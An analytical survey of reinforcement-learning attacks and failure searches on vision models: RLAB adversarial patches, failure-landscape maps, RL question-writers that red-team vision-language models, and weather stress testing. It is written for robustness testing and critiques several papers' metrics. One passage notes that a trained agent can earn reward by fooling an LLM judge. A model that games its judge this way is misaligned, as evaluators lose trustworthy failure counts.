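The agent can also mix filters by choosing one at each step before it chooses the numbers of patches. Sarkar and colleagues set the doses so that each filter adds about the same L2 distance. One of their examples combines all four filters and reaches a wrong label after 176 steps, at an L2 distance of 4.45. In *Robustness and Visual Explanation for Black Box Image, Video, and ECG Signal*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ECG recordings, which they cut into short segments, and to video, where each patch lasts for several frames.

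### The probability-dilution reward

The agent's reward depends on how far the probability has moved away from the correct class. Sarkar and colleagues call this probability dilution, or PD. With p(g) for the probability of the correct class and p(1) to p(n) for those of its n strongest rivals, it is

PD = −1/log(1/p(g)) + 1/log(1/p(1)) + … + 1/log(1/p(n))

and the reward for a step is the change in PD divided by the added L2 distance:

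R = ΔPD / ΔL2

This example uses natural logarithms and a single rival class. Before the step, a classifier gives "beagle" a probability of 0.90 and "basset" 0.05. Since 1/ln(1/0.90) = 9.49 and 1/ln(1/0.05) = 0.33, PD is −9.49 + 0.33 = −9.16. The step lowers "beagle" to 0.60 and raises "basset" to 0.30, which makes PD −1.96 + 0.83 = −1.13, an increase of 8.03. If the step adds 0.4 to the L2 distance, about as much as noise on three patches of a clean picture, the reward is 8.03 / 0.4, or about 20.

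The next 30-point fall earns much less, even though it is the one that changes the label:

| "Beagle" | "Basset" | Change in PD | Reward if the step adds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.005 to 0.05 | 90.15 | 225 |
| 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 8.03 | 20 |
| 0.60 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.55 | 1.97 | 5 |

For the same added distance, the reward is by far the largest when the agent first lowers the probability p of a confident prediction. This is because 1/ln(1/p) is nearly 1/(1 − p) when p is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. This may help the agent learn at the start of a search, when p hardly changes and a reward based on the drop in p would give almost no signal. But the formula contains no bonus for causing a misclassification.

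As the search goes on, dividing by ΔL2 has the opposite effect. The first dose of noise raises the L2 distance from 0 to 0.245, while the hundredth, on a fresh patch, raises it by about 0.012, from 2.44 to 2.45. The same change in PD therefore gives about twenty times as much reward at the hundredth dose as at the first. Which effect is larger depends on the photograph.

The ratio also gives the agent an incentive to split a change into more steps. The rewards in the earlier beagle example added up to what the auditor cares about, but a sum of ratios doesn't. If a change of 8 in PD for 0.4 of L2 happens in one step, the agent receives a reward of 20. If it happens in two equal halves, the agent receives 20 for each half. The discount factor of 0.95 reduces the second reward by only 5%, so the agent still gets almost twice as much for using an extra query.

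Restoring patches can even make the denominator negative. A patch may have collected several doses, and undoing them all can reduce the L2 distance by more than the new doses add. If PD rises by 1 and the distance falls by 0.1, the published formula gives a reward of −10, even though this is the best kind of step. A working program presumably guards against this, for example by setting a minimum for ΔL2, but the formula doesn't include such a rule.

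### Undoing moves instead of looking ahead

Sarkar and colleagues compare the search to a board game. A chess program looks several moves ahead because a move that seems weak now may set up a strong one later. With N possible moves at each step, looking d steps ahead involves on the order of N^d sequences. For 12,544 patches, that is about 157 million sequences at two steps and about 2 trillion at three.

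Sarkar and colleagues argue that the search doesn't need to look ahead because distorting a patch, unlike making a chess move, can be undone. The search measures every patch once in the current image and corrects earlier mistakes by restoring patches that no longer contribute. They describe this as equivalent to replaying all the moves in one step, and as a reduction in complexity from O(N^d) to O(N).

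RLAB needs much less computation per step than tree search, but so does any greedy search, which takes whatever looks best at the moment and is also O(N) per step. Tree search needs more computation because it finds combinations that a greedy search misses. In the beagle example, altering both the muzzle and the ears did far more than dimming the grass, although each did little alone. RLAB tests each patch alone, so its ranking would put the grass first and the other two far down the list. The agent can't select the muzzle directly because it only chooses how many patches to take from the top of the ranking, up to eight.

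Restoring the grass later wouldn't necessarily help, because the muzzle still looks unimportant on its own. A search that can undo moves is better than one that only adds distortion, but it isn't equivalent to a tree search. Sarkar and colleagues don't report how often its results would match those of a tree search, which they could have tested on small pictures with large patches.

### Results on 1,000 photographs

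Sarkar and colleagues used 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs to train the agent and took 1,000 test photographs from the rest. The main victim model was ResNet-50. RLAB found a misclassification for all 1,000 photographs, with an average of 178 queries. The table shows some of the other black-box attacks they list:

| Attack | Average queries | Largest L2 | Mean L2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
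| RLAB, Gaussian noise | 178 | 4.74 | 2.48 | 100% |
| LeBA | 178.7 | 16.37 | not given | 99.9% |
| CG-Attack | 210 | not given | not given | 97.3% |
| Square Attack | 401 | 5 | not given | 99.8% |
| EigenBA | 518 | 5 | 3.6 | 98% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1,665 | 5 | 3.98 | 98.6% |

Square Attack changes square regions at random positions and keeps the changes that work. CG-Attack starts from perturbation patterns learned on other models. Unlike RLAB, which here adds only noise, both can add any colour, and Square Attack leaves visible red and green blocks as a result.

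Two details of the comparison favour the competitors. They could use up to 10,000 queries per photograph, while RLAB could use only 3,500. The query averages also exclude photographs on which an attack failed, so the average for an attack with a 97.3% success rate omits its hardest cases.

RLAB's lead is smaller or absent on some other networks. On VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, Sarkar and colleagues report that RLAB needed 98 queries with a 100% success rate, while CG-Attack needed 77 with a 99.4% success rate. On Inception-V3, the two methods needed nearly the same number of queries, 132 for RLAB and 139 for CG-Attack. On ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 images, RLAB needed 60 queries and CG-Attack needed 81.6.

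The 2025 table lists an average of 68.6 queries and no success rate for TIMI, an attack that relies on transfer from other models. The 68.6, which would beat RLAB if it were a correct query count, is probably a success rate in the wrong column, since the 2023 tables list TIMI's success rates as 49 on Inception-V3 and 51.3 on VGG-16.

The figures for RLAB also vary between tables. For the same setting, 2 by 2 patches with noise of variance 0.005, the tables list 166, 169, 178 and 179 queries. The mean L2 is 4.01 or 4.03 in the 2023 workshop papers, but 2.48 in Sarkar and colleagues' paper on test sets and in later papers. Sarkar, Mousavi and colleagues (2022) claimed in the first version, *Measuring Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack Using Reinforcement Learning*, that RLAB was 42%, 32% and 31% better than Square Attack in queries on ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and VGG-16. The 2023 abstracts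 repeat these numbers, but the query counts in those papers' tables give reductions of 58%, 62% and 31%.

### Larger patches

Larger patches need fewer measurements, but they spread noise over parts of the picture that don't matter. Sarkar and colleagues tested five sizes on the same photographs, always with Gaussian noise and always with a success rate of 100%:

| Patch size | Patches in the picture | Average queries | Mean L2 |
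|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12,544 | 178 | 2.48 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,136 | 197 | 11.29 |
| 8 × 8 | 784 | 188 | 17.52 |
| 16 × 16 | 196 | 133 | 32.16 |
| 32 × 32 | 49 | 114 | 63.45 |

Adding one dose of this noise to every pixel of the photograph would give an L2 of about 27. With patches of 16 by 16 or larger, the search changes the picture more than that. At 32 by 32 the L2 is more than twice 27, so many patches must have received several doses, and the result can hardly be called a smallest distortion.

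The jump from 2.48 to 11.29 between the two smallest patch sizes is probably exaggerated. The 2023 version of this table has an L2 of 4.03 for 2 by 2 patches, and its other four rows are identical to those of 2025. Sarkar and colleagues seem to have updated only the first row after improving the method. The increase from 4.03 to 11.29 is still large, so small patches clearly have an advantage.

### What counts as a query

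RLAB's main selling point is its low number of queries, which is hard to reconcile with its method. To rank the patches, the search has to know how a dose of distortion on each one affects the victim model. The natural way to find out is to make 12,544 copies of the photograph, each with a dose on a different patch, and run them all through the model. That would take 12,544 queries before the agent makes its first choice, but RLAB reports an average of 178 for the entire attack.

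Sarkar and colleagues answer that the measurement is a "fully parallelized one-shot filter operation" that takes a few cycles on a graphics processor. Applying the filter to all patches at once may well be one operation, but the classifier returns one set of probabilities per picture. If all 12,544 patches carry noise at the same time, those probabilities show only the combined effect, not which patch caused the damage.

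Running the copies in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce their number, and the hardware used can't process them all at once. A photograph takes up about 0.6 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format, so 12,544 copies need 7.6 gigabytes. Sarkar and colleagues processed 16 images on each processor, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. If those were 16 photographs under attack, their copies alone would need 121 gigabytes. If they were 16 altered copies, the eight processors together would need 98 rounds to measure one photograph once.

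The 2025 paper has no explicit definition of a query, but the details point to one query per step, however many altered copies the step involves:

- The limit on the number of steps and the query budget are the same number, 3,500. A single round of measurements would exceed it more than three times over.
- In the paper on test sets, Sarkar and colleagues write "steps (queries)", as if the words meant the same.
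- The workflow diagrams label the whole measurement of the patches as a query.

The results for targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong label, also fit this reading. These attacks normally need many more queries than untargeted ones. On Inception-V3, Square Attack's average rises from 352 queries to 1,112 and CG-Attack's from 139 to 2,447, but RLAB's rises only from 132 to 180. A search that obtained thousands of undisclosed pieces of information per query would produce this pattern, though it could have other causes.

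It is less clear how often the search measures the patches. According to the 2023 description by Sarkar and colleagues, it does so at every step, and the restoring of patches makes little sense otherwise. In the published listing of the algorithm, however, the measurement comes once per photograph, before the steps begin. The comparison looks very different under each count:

| What counts as one query | RLAB | CG-Attack | Square Attack |
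|---|---|---|---|
| One step, with any number of copies | 178 | 210 | 401 |
| One forward pass, patches measured once per photograph | about 12,700 | 210 | 401 |
| One forward pass, patches measured at every step | about 2.2 million | 210 | 401 |

The figure in the last row is 178 steps times 12,545 passes per step, one for each patch and one for the altered picture. It excludes the trial restorations and the clean-up, which involve far fewer patches.

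Someone attacking a classifier over the internet pays for every picture they submit. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand pictures, attacking one photograph would cost 40 cents with Square Attack and either $13 or about $2,200 with RLAB. The service would also almost certainly notice so many submissions. For this kind of attack, RLAB's claim of record efficiency is wrong by a factor of at least 30, unless its search measures the patches using fewer pictures, in some way that the papers don't describe.

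An auditor with a copy of the model is better off, because extra passes take only computing time. Hewlett Packard Enterprise expects this kind of user, since its instructions for the released code have users load the victim model from a weights file on their own machine. ResNet-50 does about 4 billion multiplications per picture, so measuring all the patches once takes about 50 trillion, which a good graphics processor can do in seconds. The relevant measure is then the number of rounds that must run one after another, and 178 against 401 is a valid comparison on that measure.

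The comparison is still uneven. Square Attack tests one picture per round to save queries. If it were allowed 12,544 pictures per round, it could try that many random squares and keep the best, and it would surely need far fewer than 401 rounds. An auditor who has the network's weights can also compute gradients to estimate the effect of every pixel in one forward and one backward pass.

Larger patches reduce the number of passes, but the method still needs more passes and a larger distortion than Square Attack. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, measuring all 49 at every step takes 5,700 passes, 14 times Square Attack's average. The distortion has an L2 norm of 63.45, compared with Square Attack's limit of 5.

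The distances don't depend on how queries are counted. A mean L2 of 2.48 with plain noise on small patches is a good result for a method that doesn't use gradients, and it is the lowest average in Sarkar and colleagues' table. The result is less impressive because the method had two million passes for each photograph and its competitors had fewer.

### Would a greedy rule do as well?

Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *How RLAB Works* says that RLAB differs from attacks with hand-crafted rules because it learns its strategy. But the measuring and ranking are also hand-crafted and involve no learning. It would be useful to know how well the search performs with the same ranking but no agent.

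Sarkar and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind in 2023, against ResNet-50. They replaced the agent with a fixed number N, tuned beforehand, so that every step distorted N + 1 patches and restored N:

| Who sets N | Average queries | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 169 | 4.03 |
| Fixed, tuned number | 210 | 5.62 |

The agent cut the number of queries by 20% and the L2 distance by 28%, which is a useful gain. By Sarkar and colleagues' count, the fixed rule already needed 191 fewer queries than Square Attack, and the agent saved another 41. More than four fifths of RLAB's query savings over Square Attack therefore come from the ranking.

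The saving in queries is probably real, since it is about three times as large as the spread between the four figures reported for RLAB's standard setting. The L2 result is less certain. Changes between versions of RLAB reduced the mean L2 from 4.03 to 2.48, which is as much as the agent gained over the fixed rule, and those changes might have helped the fixed rule too. Neither number has an error range, and the 2025 paper doesn't repeat the comparison.

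A fixed N is also a weak baseline. A stronger one would try all 36 pairs of numbers at each step and take the pair with the best immediate reward. This needs no training and adds 36 forward passes to the 12,544 that the ranking already requires. The agent could beat this baseline only by giving up some immediate reward for more later, which is the reason for using reinforcement learning. Neither the 2023 workshop papers nor the 2025 paper includes this test. They also don't show what happens without restoring patches, or how much of the low L2 comes from the clean-up, which would work just as well after any other search.

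I would guess that learning helps by tens of percent rather than by a large factor, and another attack gives some support for this.

In *Adversarial Agents* (2025), a trained agent produced up to 17% more adversarial examples with 31% fewer queries than optimisation-based attacks, including Square Attack. It did about as well on new images as on its training images.

Savings of this size have to be weighed against the training needed to get them. Sarkar and colleagues trained the agent on 80% of ImageNet's validation set, which is 40,000 photographs. If the agent attacks each photograph once and takes 178 steps each time, training uses about 7 million steps, even without counting the copies. By their count, RLAB uses 223 fewer queries per photograph than Square Attack, so a tester would have to attack about 32,000 photographs before the queries saved equaled the steps used in training.

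## Reinforcement learning that maps where a model fails

RLAB alters one photograph at a time, so each result shows only that the classifier can fail on that photograph. An engineer may also want to know which conditions cause failures in general, such as a tilted camera in poor light. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to learn which combinations of rotation, darkening and saturation make a classifier fail across many ImageNet photographs. They call the resulting map of combinations the failure landscape.

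The search doesn't favor small distortions or account for how likely each combination is, so Sagar and colleagues have a person look at the map and pick the failures that matter. In their example, a self-driving car's object detector fails equally often in rain and in snow, but the car will only drive in a tropical city. The engineers can ignore the snow and retrain the detector for rain.

### 125 settings, explored in jumps or small steps

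Rotation changes in increments of 5 degrees, darkness in increments of 0.1 and saturation in increments of 0.05. With five levels of each, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 settings. If level 0 means no change, the setting (4, 0, 1) rotates the picture by 20 degrees, leaves its darkness unchanged and changes its saturation by 0.05.

The agent can explore these settings in two ways. In macroscopic exploration, every action is a complete setting, so the agent can jump from (0, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 1) and then to (1, 3, 2). In microscopic exploration, it starts from a known setting and changes it one small increment at a time to find exactly where the failures begin. If it starts from the unaltered picture, the agent measures how much change is needed to alter the label, much as RLAB does with patches.

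Both versions train a deep Q-network much as Mnih and colleagues did for Atari games. The agent draws a random photograph from the dataset and chooses a setting, or a small change to the current one. Its reward depends on the victim model's answer. During training, the share of random actions falls from 100% to only 60%, compared with 10% for the Atari agents. This makes sense for an agent meant to map the whole space, since it needs to keep trying settings that look harmless.

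For microscopic exploration, Sagar and colleagues use the standard update, in which the learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × (largest Q(s′, a′) over all a′) − Q(s, a)]

This update moves the estimate towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Looking ahead is useful because a rotation of 5 degrees may do nothing by itself but bring the agent closer to a failure at 20 degrees.

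The macroscopic update has no term for future rewards:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − Q(s′, a′)]

That makes sense, since jumping to a complete setting doesn't set up any later action. But the printed formula subtracts the Q-value of the next action instead of the current one, so the Q-values never settle. Suppose there are two settings, one that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0, and the agent picks between them at random. The average of the two Q-values settles at 0.5, but each visit to the better setting keeps raising its Q-value by 0.5α on average, and each visit to the other keeps lowering its Q-value by the same amount.

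The intended formula probably subtracts Q(s, a). Each Q-value then becomes a running average of the rewards at that setting, which is the right quantity for a map. With this formula, macroscopic exploration hardly uses the part of reinforcement learning that deals with sequences. The neural network adds estimates for combinations of photograph and setting that have not been tried.

### A reward for confident mistakes

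The macroscopic reward depends on whether the classifier is wrong and how sure it is of its answer. With "score" for the largest class probability, the reward for a wrong label is

R = K × ln(score / (1 − score))

and the reward for a correct label is −1. The published formula also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. With K = 1, the rewards are:

| Classifier's answer | Top score | Reward |
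|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.27 | −0.99 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Correct | any | −1 |

An error earns a smaller reward than no error if the model's top score is below about 0.27. With 1,000 labels, such low scores are quite possible, especially for a dark or blurred picture where many labels seem about equally plausible.

The agent can therefore choose a setting that causes fewer errors. Suppose setting A makes the classifier fail on 60% of photographs, each time with a top score of 0.3, and setting B makes it fail on only 30%, each time with a top score of 0.9. The average reward is 0.6 × (−0.85) − 0.4 = −0.91 for A and 0.3 × 2.20 − 0.7 = −0.04 for B, so the agent will return to B, although A causes twice as many errors.

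This may be what an auditor wants, because a system can ask a person for help when its classifier is unsure, but nothing warns it when the classifier is confidently wrong. However, the map mixes how often a classifier fails with how confidently it fails, so a road operator who needs an error rate can't get one from it.

For microscopic exploration, Sagar and colleagues subtract a penalty for each step so that the agent reaches a failure quickly. Of the penalties they tried on ResNet-50, 5 worked best. With K = 1, even an error with a top score of 0.99 after a single step would earn 4.60 − 5 = −0.40, so they must have used a larger K. A larger K also raises the top score an error needs to earn as much as a correct answer under the macroscopic reward. With K = 10, that score is 0.475.

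The reward also doesn't depend on whether AlexNet classified the original photograph correctly. AlexNet misclassifies many photographs even without distortion, so the agent can earn a reward for a distortion that made no difference. Subtracting the reward for the original photograph would have separated the effect of the distortion from AlexNet's ordinary errors.

### From Q-values to a map

To draw the map, Sagar and colleagues use a softmax to turn the 125 Q-values for each photograph into probabilities, one per setting, and then average each setting's probability over the photographs. Each setting is a point in a three-dimensional plot whose axes are rotation, darkness and saturation. The point's colour shows the average, and its size shows the confidence, which is the inverse of the standard deviation. A large bright point is a setting that the agent rates as promising on nearly every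 photograph. Clicking on a point shows examples of the failures at that setting.

When a space has too many dimensions to plot, they summarise the failures in a region with a Wasserstein barycentre. This is a kind of average of several distributions, chosen to minimise the total squared distance that probability mass must move to turn each of them into it.

The values of P for each photograph add up to 1 by construction, so they only show how the settings compare with each other, not how likely the classifier is to fail. If three settings have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Q-values of −8, −9 and −10 give the same percentages, so a fragile classifier and a robust one can have identical maps.

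The confidence measures how much the agent's rating varies between photographs, not how much evidence the agent has. A neural network also produces Q-values for settings the agent has hardly tried, and these may be wrong even if they vary little between photographs. The number of times the agent has tried each setting would be a better guide to how much evidence it has.

*LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (2024), a follow-up on image generators by the same three researchers, plots the average reward of each combination instead of the softmax. That removes the problem of identical maps, because a robust model now has low values everywhere.

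A map can still show failures that a search for small distortions would miss. Sagar and colleagues trained AlexNet on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method and mapped it again. The network had become more robust near the unaltered picture but still failed at distant settings such as (3, 4, 4). Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that training on pixel perturbations hardly helps against rotations.

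### What the failure counts measure

Sagar and colleagues compared the agent with random search and four other simple searches on three classifiers. EfficientNetV2-L is the most accurate of the three on ordinary photographs, at 85.8%, while their version of ResNet-50 reaches 80.9%.

| Classifier | Count, random search | Count, best other search | Count, agent | Entropy, random search | Entropy, agent |
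|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 33 | 44 | 499 | 6.92 | 5.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 22 | 22 | 153 | 6.79 | 5.88 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 13 | 22 | 109 | 6.79 | 5.99 |

They conclude that the agent discovers more failures, and they interpret its lower entropy as greater certainty about those failures. Entropy measures how evenly a search spreads over the settings. It is 0 if everything falls on one setting and log₂(125) = 6.97 if all 125 have equal shares. An even spread over about 52 settings would have an entropy of 5.69, and one over about 121 would have an entropy of 6.92.

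The counts can't be total numbers of failures, however. AlexNet is wrong on 43.5% of undistorted photographs, so a random search that found only 33 errors would have tried about 76 pictures. That many tries could cover at most 76 settings, which limits the entropy to 6.25, but the reported value is 6.92.

The count is more likely to be the number of failures at the setting where a search found the most. Sagar and colleagues label a similar figure "Max Count" in their follow-up. This reading also fits the numbers for random search. The published reward curves run for 5,000 steps, and a random search of that length tries each setting about 40 times. If each classifier failed only as often as it does on unaltered photographs, the setting with the most failures would have about 29 by chance for AlexNet, 16 for ResNet-50 and 13 for EfficientNetV2-L. The reported counts are 33, 22 and 13.

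On this reading, 499 means that the agent recorded 499 AlexNet failures at the setting it chose most often. A policy that keeps returning to one bad setting gets a high count without finding any new kind of failure. The count also doesn't show whether the setting is especially bad, because it leaves out how many times the agent tried it. If 499 failures came from 1,000 tries, the failure rate would be about 50%, not much higher than AlexNet's 43.5% without distortion.

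The comparison also puts the simple searches at a disadvantage. The greedy search becomes more likely to pick an ImageNet class again after it finds an error there, and the threshold search stays with a class until the model gives five correct answers in a row. Neither learns which rotation or darkness causes errors, so their counts unsurprisingly stay close to random. A fairer baseline would track the average reward of each of the 125 settings and usually choose the setting with the highest average. It would need no neural network and would probably also have a high count and a low entropy.

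With 125 settings, one can also test them all, which takes 125 queries per photograph, or 125,000 for 1,000 photographs. Sagar and colleagues report that 1,000 steps of random search took 25.6 seconds with ResNet-50 and 288 seconds with EfficientNetV2-L. At those speeds, the full test would take 53 minutes for ResNet-50 and 10 hours for EfficientNetV2-L. It would measure the failure rate at every setting, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so it could not skip a setting where the model often fails. Engstrom and colleagues tested their full grid of rotations and shifts this way.

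### Larger spaces

Sagar and colleagues reply that their method is meant for spaces too large to search exhaustively. They ran it with up to 15,625 actions, the number that six transformations with five levels each would give, and found that computing time grew more slowly than exponentially. Exhaustive search would indeed be slow at this size, taking 4.6 days with ResNet-50 and 52 days with EfficientNetV2-L on 1,000 photographs at the speeds above.

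But a modest running time doesn't show that the agent finds the worst settings. In 5,000 steps it can visit at most a third of the 15,625 settings, and its network has to estimate the rest from similar ones. An ordinary regression model fitted to 5,000 random tests could also estimate them. It would be useful to compare the agent's map and the regression model's map against exhaustive tests on a few photographs.

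Their other reply concerns Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for searches in which each test takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. Sagar and colleagues found that the method tended to get stuck in local minima in large action spaces, and argue that it struggles with discrete actions and with failures scattered over separate regions. This worry is reasonable, since the errors that Engstrom and colleagues found also lay at scattered angles. But the evidence is an illustration with one standard version of the method, and Bayesian optimisation is normally used to find a single best point rather than to map failures.

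The deep Q-network had a similar weakness. In their follow-up, Sagar and colleagues searched for combinations of words that made the image generator Stable Diffusion produce poor pictures, and compared a deep Q-network with two other learning methods, PPO and A2C. PPO and A2C learn a probability for each action directly and draw their actions from those probabilities, whereas a deep Q-network usually takes the action with the highest Q-value.

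| Method | Max Count | Total reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 812 | 362,130 | 1.67 |
| PPO | 26 | 444,624 | 5.95 |
| A2C | 47 | 437,238 | 5.60 |

The deep Q-network's entropy of 1.67 corresponds to an even spread over about three combinations, compared with 62 for PPO. PPO also collected 23% more reward, although its highest count was 26. Ranking the methods by highest count would put the deep Q-network first, even though its search was the narrowest. Sagar and colleagues recommend the deep Q-network for finding one failure quickly and PPO or A2C for mapping many. The three methods did not all find the same worst combination, so a map from a single run may depend heavily on the method used.

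In *RoboMD*, a later paper on robot arms, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) use PPO with a reward penalty that grows each time the agent repeats an action. They report finding up to 23% more unique vulnerabilities than vision-language models asked to predict the failures.

Whether reinforcement learning beats random testing can depend on such details. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an earlier comparison in which reinforcement learning had outperformed random testing, but did not confirm the result. A redesigned deep-learning agent, with states and actions better suited to the problem, did outperform random testing.

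### Agents that write questions

In 2026, two groups applied the idea to vision-language models. Their agents mainly search over questions about a photograph and change the photograph only slightly or not at all.

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) borrows from fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program many varied inputs to make it crash. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes questions meant to make a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, fail. Given a photograph and one of 24 skills, such as counting or reading text, the smaller model writes questions in up to eight styles. One style flips the picture or adds mild noise. The others change the wording or the reasoning required, for example by asking how many cars there would be if someone added 20 more.

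A judge then labels each of the victim model's answers correct or incorrect, or labels the question unanswerable. For each photograph and skill, Xu and colleagues pair a high-scoring question with a low-scoring one and train the writer to make the high-scoring one more likely. Over four rounds, the victim model's accuracy fell from 86.58% to 65.53%. The victim model didn't change during the training, so its accuracy fell because the questions became harder. Its typical weaknesses included counting above five and a tendency to answer "yes".

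The questions also caused errors in models that were not used in the training. This effect peaked after about four rounds, because the writer then became too specialised in the weaknesses of its own victim model.

The size of the effect on GPT-4o is unclear because two tables disagree. The first gives GPT-4o a failure rate of 34.47% on the trained writer's questions, and the second gives it an accuracy of 83.86%, which implies a failure rate of 16.14%. The first table probably has the wrong model name, because 34.47% is exactly the failure rate of Qwen2.5-VL-32B after training, and two other figures in that table also match results that Xu and colleagues report elsewhere for that model. If so, GPT-4o's failure rate is 16.14%.

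*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a questioner model trained with reinforcement learning on 1,000 photographs. The questioner receives a reward when its question is valid and the victim model answers it wrongly, and the reward is larger if the question differs in meaning and wording from earlier ones. With the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in both roles, the victim model failed on 47.58% of the valid questions. The failure rate was 39.89% with the best method that didn't use reinforcement learning and 32.20% with the untrained questioner.

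Jain and colleagues write in their conclusion that their method found 16% more failures than the best baseline, 126 compared with 109. These figures are counts of the distinct skills that the questions tested, such as reading signs or comparing parts, rather than failures. A skill counts if more than 20 valid questions require it, whether or not the victim model answered them correctly. The count also rose with the number of questions the agent asked per photograph during training, from 78 with one question to 126 with two and 137 with four.

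### Diversity and the judge

Removing the rewards for diversity shows how much a failure rate can gain from repetition:

| Diversity rewarded | Failure rate on valid questions | Distinct skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.70% | 108 |
| Meaning | 56.54% | 118 |
| Meaning and wording | 47.58% | 126 |

Without these rewards, the questioner settled on a few templates, such as "How many…", that the victim model often got wrong. It found about 50% more failures per question asked, after accounting for invalid questions, but tested fewer skills than the untrained questioner. This version suits a tester who wants to find as many failures as possible, but the version with the lowest failure rate in the table is better for learning where the model is weak.

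Judge errors also affect these rates, because a newly written question has no answer key, whereas a distorted photograph keeps its original label. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge each answer five times and accepted its verdict if it was consistent and confident. These verdicts matched human judgments 88.12% of the time. The less confident ones matched only 61.14% of the time, so people judged those cases.

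Even with 88% agreement, the judge can report many false failures. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is wrong 12% of the time in either direction. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge marks 88 of the 100 incorrect answers and 108 of the 900 correct ones as wrong, so more than half of the reported failures are false. Training can make this worse, because the agent earns the same reward for confusing the judge as for confusing the victim model. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people label the answers in their final evaluation.

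Jain and colleagues use one model as the judge during training and another, Gemini 3 Flash, for the final evaluation, so the questioner can't raise its final score by exploiting quirks that only the training judge has. Gemini's judgments matched people's 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether the answer was wrong. If it made errors equally often in both directions and for every method, the true failure rates would be about 45% for the trained questioner and 30% for the best baseline, a larger gap than reported.

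Mistakes by the judge could also account for part of the gap. The trained questioner writes longer and more convoluted questions as it learns, such as one about the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, and a judge may well make more mistakes on these than on simple ones. Jain and colleagues report that their human study confirms the improvement, but the 75% agreement is an average over all the answers. Separate rates for each method would show whether the judge favours the trained questioner.

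## Searching for failures in rain, snow and fog

A search for weather failures must stay within what weather can do, whereas an agent that writes questions can ask anything that confuses the model. Fog, for example, covers the whole scene, not just the few patches where a classifier is weakest. It also hides distant objects more than near ones and persists from one video frame to the next. But a few physical quantities, such as visibility or the density and direction of raindrops, describe most of how weather changes an image.

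For fog, one quantity can be enough. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts how researchers turned clear street scenes into foggy ones with the Koschmieder model, which computes each pixel's new colour as

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d)

Here J is the colour in clear air, A the colour of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. By one convention, visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 20 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast and a sign 100 metres away keeps 5%. Given the distances, a single number determines how every pixel changes, whereas RLAB chooses among 12,544 patches.

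In video, the weather also has to move correctly. In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) point out that a snowflake should disappear behind objects, that a near flake should cross more of the picture than a distant one, and that a fog cloud between two objects should stay between them when the camera turns. Of the eight earlier weather attacks they compare, only one accounted for depth and none accounted for time.

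### Rewarding the most likely failure

With enough simulated rain, a tester can make almost any camera system fail, so it is more useful to know which failures are likely. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding, but the disturbances can just as well be bursts of rain. With x(t) for the disturbance at step t and s(t) for the state of the simulation, the objective is to

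maximise p(x(0) | s(0)) × p(x(1) | s(1)) × …, subject to the last state being a failure

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances, and its reward has three cases:

- If the run ends in a failure, the agent receives a fixed reward that is zero or more.
- If the run ends without one, it pays a penalty, ideally larger the further the run was from failing.
- At every other step, it receives ln p(x | s), which is a charge that grows as the disturbance becomes less likely.

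The log-probability of each step's weather is added to the reward. Because logarithms turn products into sums, these terms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Suppose that in each step light rain has a probability of 0.2 and a storm 0.001, and the weather is otherwise dry. A car's camera system loses the vehicle ahead after three steps of light rain or one step of storm. The reward for a failure is 0, and the penalty for ending without one is 1,000.

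| Sequence | Probability | Failure? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry, dry | 0.51 | No | −1,000.67 |
| Light rain three times | 0.008 | Yes | −4.83 |
| One step of storm | 0.001 | Yes | −6.91 |

The agent learns to prefer the light rain, which is eight times as likely as the storm. A search for the quickest failure would have returned the storm.

The ranking depends on whether the probabilities account for weather persisting from one step to the next. Rain that is falling now will probably still be falling a second later. If light rain has a probability of 0.2 at the first step and continues with a probability of 0.99 at each later step, ten steps of it have a probability of 18%. Treating the steps as independent would give 0.2 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 1 in 10 million, and the storm would rank as more likely. Lee and colleagues let the probabilities depend on the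 state, so a tester can avoid this mistake by including the current weather in the state.

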